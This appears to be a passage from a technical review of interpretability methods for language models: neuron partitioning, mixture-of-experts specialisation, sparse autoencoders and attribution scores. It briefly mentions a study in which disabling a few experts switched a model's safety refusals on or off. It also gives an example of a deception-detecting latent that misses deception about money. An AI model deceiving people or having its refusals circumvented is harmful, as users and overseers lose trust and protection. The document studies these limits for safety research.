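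Yu and colleagues start from an activation matrix *A*, with a row for each MLP neuron in every layer and a column for each text sample. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the sample's tokens. They then rescale each row to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that each entry shows whether the neuron is more or less active than usual. A partition divides the rows and columns together into *K* modules, each with a set of neurons *U*ₖ and a set of samples *S*ₖ. Every neuron and every sample belongs to exactly one module. They describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function, so they imposed the absence of overlap rather than finding it.

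The best partition is the one that maximises the product of a density and a balance score:

density = the average of *A* over all pairs of a neuron and a sample in the same module

balance = *K* / Σ 1/(|*U*ₖ||*S*ₖ|)

The density is high when neurons are unusually active on their own module's samples. The balance score is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples. Harmonic means are very sensitive to small values, so one tiny module lowers the score.

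Trying every partition is impossible, so the algorithm, called IterD, improves a single partition step by step. It starts from a rough grouping, such as one produced by k-means. It then moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest objective, and does the same for each sample. It repeats both passes until nothing moves. Like spectral clustering, it can stop at a partition that isn't the best.

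Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a sample's category from its average activation in each module, and tested it on new samples. There were seven categories, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with the best of the five alternatives in each case:

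| Modules | Objective, IterD (millions) | Objective, best alternative | Accuracy, IterD | Accuracy, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.9 | 34.6 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| 15 | 11.3 | 2.1 | 81.7% | 77.5% |
| 20 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 81.4% | 78.9% |

The objective columns don't mean much, because IterD maximises this objective and the other methods don't. Most of the gap at 20 modules also comes from balance, since IterD's balance score was more than nine times that of k-means, while its density was only about 14% higher. Accuracy is a fairer test, and IterD wins by 2 to 5 percentage points. But the comparison includes no random groups of neurons, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from the grouping.

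The choice of data also made a hard partition easier to find. Yu and colleagues used 1,200 samples from each of seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation, and kept only samples that fitted a single category. This mostly excluded text that needs two skills at once, which would show whether modules share neurons.

With five modules, a language model's summaries of each module's most activating samples led to the labels role-playing, information retrieval, non-English text, writing, and maths and code. With 20 modules, programming and writing split into narrower types. A heatmap for ten modules in the largest model shows neurons highly active on their own module's samples and not on others. The heatmap can exaggerate this selectivity because every row of the matrix averages zero, so a neuron with above-average activity on its own samples must have below-average activity on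 the rest. A neuron with an activation of 10 on code and 9 on everything else gets the same row as one with 1 on code and 0 elsewhere. Both look like pure coding neurons, but ablating the first would affect every kind of text.

### What the balance term assumes

Yu and colleagues added the balance score because maximising density alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones, but this builds in the assumption that modules are similar in size. Suppose that ten neurons and ten samples truly form two modules, one with eight neurons active on eight samples and the other with two neurons active on the other two samples. After rescaling, this correct division has a density of 0.59 and a balance of 7.5, so it scores 4.4. Moving two neurons and two samples from the large module to the small one, where they don't belong, lowers the density to 0.35 but raises the balance to 22.2, so the wrong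 division scores much higher, at 7.7.

The partitions of Qwen2.5 show the same pressure. The 3-billion-parameter model has 396,288 MLP neurons, and the method used 7,000 samples to find the modules. With five modules, the balance score can't exceed 111 million, and it reaches that only if all the modules are equal. IterD's partition scored 106.8 million, so each module must have received roughly a fifth of the neurons. It would be a strange coincidence if the model really devoted about as much space to role-playing as to maths and code.

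This assumption is unhelpful for safety. A dangerous capability is likely to be narrow, involving few neurons and few samples in an ordinary dataset, and the balance term penalises such small modules.

### Why neurons that are active together need not compute together

In the sum-and-difference network, n1 and n2 are always active together but contribute to different outputs. The same can easily happen in a language model. If most of the French text in a dataset is poetry, neurons that recognise French and neurons that handle line breaks will be active on the same samples and end up in one group, even though they may have no influence on each other. Adding French news reports to the dataset might separate them.

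Neurons can also serve the same function without being active together. For example, one neuron might detect English quotation marks and another French ones, with both feeding a later neuron that tracks whether a quotation is open. Few samples would activate both detectors, so a method that groups neurons by the samples that activate them would probably separate the two. Deleting the group with the English detector would then leave the model able to track quotations in French.

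Similar activity therefore suggests that neurons share a function, but an intervention is needed to confirm it. Yu and colleagues report no ablations of their modules. Hod and colleagues ablated activity-based groups in image classifiers and found no sign that the groups specialised by class.

### Communities in Llama models

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped larger units and tested the groups by training them. Their modules are whole weight matrices, seven per layer, in three Llama-family models. They had GPT-3.5 label each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the cognitive skills it requires, from a list of 53 that includes working memory and planning. For each dataset, they then pruned the weights that mattered least and recorded how much of each module remained. This produced one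 table linking skills to datasets and another linking datasets to modules, and multiplying the two gives each module a skill profile. Modules are strongly linked if their profiles overlap, and skills are strongly linked if they rely on the same modules. The Louvain algorithm then finds communities in the module network and in the skill network.

The communities of skills did not match psychologists' categories, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Their scores on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give, ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08. But this is weak evidence about the models, because if GPT-3.5 tends to list two skills for the same datasets, the calculation links them regardless of how the Llama model handles them.

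The communities of modules had significantly different mixes of skills. To see whether this mattered, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community to datasets that needed its skills and fine-tuned only the modules in that community. Fine-tuning changed these modules' weights more than those of random sets of the same size, but accuracy was not clearly better than with the random sets. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best.

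The random sets were a demanding comparison because each replaced a module with one of the same type one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may well do similar things. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs it. Still, if each community handled a separate skill, training the community for a given skill should help more than training its neighbours.

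### Experts as a division built into the model

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have a built-in hard partition. Each MoE layer replaces the usual MLP block with several smaller networks, called experts, and every neuron in an expert belongs to that expert alone. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, since each token passes through only a few experts.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard version of this, called top-*k* routing. A small router multiplies the token's representation *x* by a weight matrix to get one score per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest numbers and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its number:

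*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), over the *k* selected experts

With four experts, *k* = 2 and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The output is then 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and uses 4 per token. Several experts therefore process the same token, even though each neuron belongs to only one expert.

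Without correction, the router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing term that rewards an even spread. This can make experts less specialised by subject. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the term pushes the router to spread medical tokens across all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and others in which balancing over small batches removed specialisation by topic. Unlike the balance term in Yu and colleagues' method, the load-balancing term changes the model itself.

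Researchers can also divide an ordinary model's neurons into experts after training. MoEfication, which Zhang and others published in 2022, groups the neurons of an MLP block into experts and uses a router to run only some experts on each input. This saves computation as long as the neurons in an expert are idle at the same time, whether or not they work together when active.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

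The first reports disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic. According to Wang and colleagues, the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reports found that texts from different subjects used clearly different experts. The Mixtral report found no obvious pattern by topic. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that experts separate well-defined clusters in synthetic data, but specialisation is hard to measure in models trained on real text.

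Wang and colleagues explain part of the confusion by pointing out that the router is just a matrix, so tokens with similar representations must get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The subject of the text affects routing only by shaping those representations. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday text and in code. It shared fewer in later layers, where the representation contains more of the context. Tokens with quite different representations can also share experts. In the deeper layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects used almost the same experts.

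Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects. Because an expert can receive a token and still output almost nothing, they labelled each expert by looking at the passages where it added most to the residual stream. These labels predicted activity well for most experts.

Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that leads the router to choose an expert, and found much less unity. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted the choice of each expert, and grouped them by meaning into about 50 clusters. The features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.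 One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

These results can be reconciled, since an expert may be most active on one task and also do many others. Lasy and colleagues also tested labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method on more ordinary text, where only 15% of the examples involved the expert in question. On gpt-oss-20b, these labels had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.38, compared with 0.49 for descriptions that listed several unrelated features and 0.26 for always answering "yes". The narrow labels are therefore informative, but they leave out much of what experts do.

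Specialization by subject is easier to see in individual neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six MoE models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which depends on its activation, its outgoing weights and the weight the router gives its expert. A highly active neuron can score low if its outgoing weights are small. For each subject, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

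Two different samples of text on the same subject gave sets of top neurons that overlapped by 58 to 74%, depending on the model. For different subjects, the overlap was 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the sets are distinct but far from disjoint. Task format also mattered, as multiple-choice questions and free-form text with similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several set sizes.

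Zhou and colleagues let a neuron belong to several sets, and only 28 to 40% of the neurons in a set belonged to no other, although some of the overlap was between two formats of the same subject. Most of these exclusive neurons were in the 13 to 23% of experts where their subject had more than its usual share, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects.

Deleting an expert is therefore a poor way to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, even though the architecture makes experts easy to delete. Lasy and colleagues mention two 2026 studies in which removing experts had selective effects. In one, a model kept most of its ability to write code after losing half its experts. In the other, disabling a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but don't show that it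 does nothing else.

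## Feature dictionaries, in which parts overlap

Most of the methods described so far assign each neuron, weight matrix or expert to a single part, and treat overlap between parts as a flaw. Feature dictionaries allow overlap. Their parts are directions in activation space, usually many more than there are neurons, and one neuron can contribute to thousands of them. If superposition is as common as many researchers believe, only a division like this can give every feature its own part.

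Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscientists of the 1990s, who broke natural images down into sums of a few basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector *x* of activations, turns it into a longer list *z* in which most numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. In slightly shorter notation, it is:

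encoder: *z* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*z*) + α*A*

Each position in *z* is called a latent. Researchers use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the network represents, since the two may not match.

The encoder matrix *E* has a row for each latent. The dot product of *x* with that row measures how far *x* points in the row's direction. The bias *b* shifts the result (a negative bias works as a threshold), and the nonlinear function *σ* turns most of the results into zeros. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is one latent's direction in activation space. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector *c*.

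If *x* comes from an MLP layer, *D* is a membership table like the ones for the four-neuron layer, with neurons as rows and latents as columns. Its entries are graded and can be negative, and a neuron can have large entries in many columns.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalises codes that aren't sparse, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the second term, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct everything perfectly in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the loss would favour meaningful latents. Some designs need the third term because some latents never fire, and ordinary training can't improve a latent that is always zero. The third term trains these dead latents to reconstruct whatever the others missed.

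Training needs an *S* that changes smoothly, so ReLU SAEs use the sum of the activations instead of the more obvious number of active latents, which changes in jumps. Penalizing the sum makes the SAE underestimate the activations. For one latent with a true strength of 1 and an activation of *z*, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. Training could also lower the sum without changing the reconstruction by making the columns of *D* longer and the activations smaller, so researchers fix each column's length at 1.

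Two newer designs avoid this penalty. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set activations below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged.

Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 latents, but each averaged only 35 to 44 active at a time.

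An SAE describes activations at one place in the network but doesn't explain how the network computed them. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it reads an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output as a sparse sum of feature vectors (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). Each latent reads one direction and writes another, so it can stand in for part of the block's computation. In cross-layer transcoders, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) implements, latents that read from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats interpretability researcher Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may predict the output accurately without using the network's own mechanism. Methods that split up the weights are less exposed to this problem because their components add up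 to the network's actual weights.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, along unit directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ that are 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is −½, and the three add up to zero. Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

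| Features present | Activation | Inner products | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | *d*₁ + *d*₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder recovers a single feature exactly, two features at half strength each, and three features not at all. The activation is the same when all three are present as when none is, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the activation.

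When two features are present, the information needed to identify them is still there. If we know that at most two features are present and that strengths can't be negative, only features 1 and 2 at full strength could have produced *d*₁ + *d*₂. Older dictionary methods, which search for the best code for each input separately, could find this answer. Barez and colleagues point out that such searches are too slow for modern language models, so SAEs compute the code in one step.

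No choice of weights and biases would let that one step work for every pair. Latent 1 would have to output 1 for *d*₁, *d*₁ + *d*₂ and *d*₁ + *d*₃, so adding *d*₂ or *d*₃ must not change its output. But since *d*₁ = −(*d*₂ + *d*₃), adding *d*₁ would not change it either, and the latent would output 1 whether or not feature 1 was present.

As with two features sharing a single number, these failures add little error on average if the features are rare. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected squared error over all three is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, or about 0.004 at *p* = 0.05. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third would raise the expected error to 0.05.

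Sparsity is therefore an assumption about the network's features. Raising λ makes the code sparser, but it doesn't change how many features are present at once. If many are present, an SAE will still produce a short list of features, which may be wrong.

### What each type of encoder can pick out

The choice of encoder adds assumptions about how the network arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. A latent can pick out a concept cleanly only if this region can fit the concept.

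| Encoder | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

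Suppose a network represents temperature as a position along a line, with "warm" between "cold" and "hot". A ReLU latent that fires for warm must also fire for either cold or hot, because no single flat boundary can separate the middle of a line from both ends. TopK latents compete to fire, so the regions where they fire can be more flexible. But *k* is the same for every input, so a TopK SAE uses as many latents for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

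Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each cluster of points stood for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could separate. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when *k* exceeded the number of dimensions in that cluster, so a *k* large enough for the 6-dimensional cluster was far too small for the 126-dimensional one.

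Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder called SpaDE, in which each latent responds to inputs near a learned point. The number of latents it uses can vary between inputs. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes split one concept into several. The researchers offer it as an example of fitting an encoder to the data and don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose.

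All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, but superposition is hardest to untangle when several concepts are present at once. The results still show that a network can represent a concept for which an SAE has no clean latent. The concept may be spread over several latents or left in the reconstruction error, so a search of the dictionary can miss it.

### Curved sets of features

Some concepts form continuous shapes rather than separate clusters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sets of sentences that varied mainly in one thing, such as temperature, colour or the day of the week. The activations for each set lay along a smooth curve or surface, which the researchers call a manifold. The days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the centre of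 the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday examples, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

An SAE can represent such a loop in several ways. The loop lies roughly in a plane, so a few latents could together represent every day, with activations that vary around the loop. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. In shattering, different latents represent different stretches of the loop, for example one for each day. Dilution is a mixture in which many latents overlap and no small group can reconstruct the whole loop.

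They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama and found dilution on average across all of them. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

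A single latent is therefore often too small a part, and capturing the model's whole representation of years would require a group of them. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents in the same group often point in quite different directions, so comparing directions did not recover the groups. Looking at which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude one another worked better. This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one that tracks uncertainty in scientific writing. They consider it a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

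### When the features can be recovered at all

Sometimes the activations don't contain enough information to determine which concepts produced them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give an example in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Suppose a signal is on half the time. Two different explanations predict exactly the same data. In the first, two concepts are equally common, and one always turns the signal on while the other always turns it off. In the second, one concept is present three quarters of the time and turns the signal on in two out of three cases, while the other is present the rest of the time and always leaves it off.

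Editing a concept would have different effects under the two explanations. Squires and Ravikumar argue that methods for extracting concepts therefore need explicit assumptions that rule out all explanations but one before people rely on the methods to steer a model or make it forget something.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) works out such assumptions for a network that learns to classify inputs. Hidden variables produce the inputs, and the correct labels may depend only on a smaller number of combinations of these variables. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are such combinations, the part of the best representation that affects the answer is a linear function of the variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the variables can't be recovered even up to linear mixing.

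A linear representation can still mix the variables together. They can be separated if at most *k* of them are non-zero at a time and no set of 2*k* or fewer of their directions is linearly dependent, which means that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. In the 120-degree example, any two directions are independent but all three together are not, so the condition holds only for *k* = 1. (Knowing that strengths can't be negative is what made two features recoverable there.)

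Zhou and Klindt also prove that, in one of their settings, the best network gives each variable its own neuron if the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, activations can't be negative, and there is pressure to keep them small. In that case a hard partition would be correct and a dictionary unnecessary.

These theorems describe networks that have reached the best possible solution, and they assume a search for the sparsest code rather than an SAE's one-step encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs themselves and finds that the common TopK design does not reliably lead to one solution. Even two SAEs with nearly the same dictionary can activate different latents on the same input.

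### Two runs, different dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). If the latents were the network's own units, one would expect them to have all three properties.

Uniqueness is easy to test by training two SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two such SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

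SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP in the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents across seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so each SAE lacked some meaningful latents that another had.

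The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with the sum penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of the latents in smaller ReLU SAEs matched.

A much larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The 75% figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

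Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the reconstruction did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents were more likely to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

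The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together the latents covered much the same region of activation space. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which several true features shared a few dimensions. The SAEs found the right region each time but divided it differently. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that many sets of latents can cover a curved set of activations equally well. In GPT-2, though, the region's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing the region does little to locate any one feature.

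The average contribution of unstable latents isn't very reassuring for a safety claim. Latents that fire rarely are less likely to reappear on average, and a narrow dangerous capability may depend on such latents. Removing them may barely change the model's general performance but still affect that capability.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in the late layers of 13 publicly available transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active latents were almost copies of single MLP neurons. The other latents varied more between training runs and had no stable counterpart in the MLP. The latents that correspond to units of the network are therefore the ones for which a dictionary was least necessary. Transcoders were still better at reconstructing the MLP's output and finding specific concepts, but a pruned set of neurons was a more faithful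 replacement for the MLP.

Better training can make runs agree more, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports large gains in agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also reports that an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, seemed stable only because the runs started from the same initial values. Stability alone wouldn't show that the latents are the network's own units, because a training method could produce the same wrong latents in every run.

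It also isn't obvious when two latents count as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or fire in perfect proportion and have directions at right angles. What matters for an ablation is their effect on the output. If small changes to the activations always affect the output in the same way, this can be calculated as:

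similarity of effect = similarity of activation × similarity of the directions' effects on the output

A match between decoder directions alone therefore doesn't guarantee that ablating either latent would do the same thing.

### Missing latents and compound latents

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, which the reconstruction then includes twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This threshold predicted the effect on the error fairly well.

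By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, which had 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary had no similar latent, and its reconstruction error rose by 0.59 on inputs where this latent was active, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. Reconstruction error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so even the largest was probably incomplete.

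Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because some of their latents are compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine compounds even if the network keeps colour and shape separate.

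One way to look for compounds among an SAE's latents is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their decoder directions. For a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a latent's more basic directions, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

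The meta-SAE's ingredients explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Einstein could also be a single unit in the network even if its direction resembles the one for science. Still, many of the ingredients resembled latents from a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2, so the larger dictionary had apparently combined features that the smaller one kept separate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features.

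### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". This does little harm, since anyone who wants all the words beginning with L can use both latents.

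Feature absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one feature always comes with another, as "the word *short*" does with "starts with S". An SAE can then build "starts with S" into the latent for *short*, so the general "starts with S" latent no longer activates on that word.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let *s* be a unit direction for "starts with S" and *t* a unit direction for "short", at right angles to *s*. The activation for the word "short" is *s* + *t*. A ReLU SAE's penalty is proportional to the sum of its latents' activations. With one latent for each direction, both are active at strength 1, so the sum is 2. If the second latent instead points along (*s* + *t*)/√2, it can reconstruct the word by itself at strength √2, which reduces the sum to about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, because "short" never occurs without its S. The first latent still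 fires for other words beginning with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present.

They found the same thing in an SAE that Google DeepMind had trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The general feature therefore still affected behaviour, but as part of the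 latent for "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% of the cases that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) gets right. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

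People usually label a latent by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. These examples can't reveal absorption because the latent fired on all of them. Suppose a developer uses a latent that fires on deceptive text as an alarm. If a separate latent for deception about money has absorbed the general feature, the alarm won't go off when the model deceives someone about money. Ablating the alarm latent wouldn't remove that kind of deception either.

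A smaller dictionary doesn't reliably solve the problem. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features may merge features that tend to occur together, which researchers call hedging. Better optimisation doesn't help either, because the usual loss favours absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that a general feature and a specific one can't normally coexist at the optimum, and that absorption makes them stable by turning them into features that never occur together. One remedy is to change the loss. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to penalties that score each sample separately, and adds a term that encourages consistency across samples. This reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction.

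### Useful without being unique

Many researchers accept these results and use SAEs anyway. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. This seems reasonable when the goal is to generate hypotheses. A researcher who notices a latent for flattery can ablate or strengthen it and see what the model does. The result is informative even if another SAE would have divided the space differently.

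Dictionary features also seem easier for people to understand than neurons, at least for images. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) compared the two in three online experiments with 481 participants. The participants looked at images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary feature in an image classifier (ResNet50 or VGG16), and had to recognise the common pattern in new images. They did consistently better with the dictionary features, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is good evidence that the features look coherent to people, but the experiments didn't test whether the networks use them.

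Latents that look coherent can also mislead. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others in which SAEs produced latents with plausible descriptions even when trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at random values. The partly random versions were only 3 to 8% worse at detecting a known concept from their five best latents.

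SAEs have no clear advantage when people already know what they are looking for. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE latent matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested an improved design on 113 classification datasets and found only marginal gains over ordinary SAEs. It cites an earlier study by Kantamneni and others in which SAE features offered little advantage on the same datasets. A dictionary is probably most valuable for finding things that nobody thought to label, such as scientific uncertainty, for which Bhalla and colleagues found latents.

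How much uniqueness and completeness matter depends on what someone does with a latent. A researcher who uses one to collect examples of deception can tolerate missed cases and look for more by other means, but a developer who deletes it to make a model safe can't tolerate them, because whatever the latent didn't capture is still in the model.

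## Graded attribution scores and the groups built from them

Attribution scores help find the components that produce a particular answer, whereas a feature dictionary only lists things a layer may represent. A researcher chooses an output, such as the probability of the correct next word, and scores every neuron or attention head by how much it contributed. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how many parts the network has or whether they overlap. However, different ways of measuring a contribution can give the same component completely different scores.

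### Three ways to score a component

The most literal way is direct ablation, which removes one component and leaves everything else intact:

ablation score = *m*(intact network) − *m*(network without the component)

Here *m* is the output of interest. This takes a separate run for every component, so the compute adds up quickly. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model that many of these studies use, has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 MLP neurons.

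Activation times gradient estimates all of these scores at once. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*h* is the rate at which *m* changes when a component's activation *h* changes slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing the component would lower *m* by:

gradient score = *h* × ∂*m*/∂*h*

A single backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradient for every component. To replace an activation with its value on a second prompt rather than with zero, researchers use the difference between the two activations in place of *h*, a method called attribution patching.

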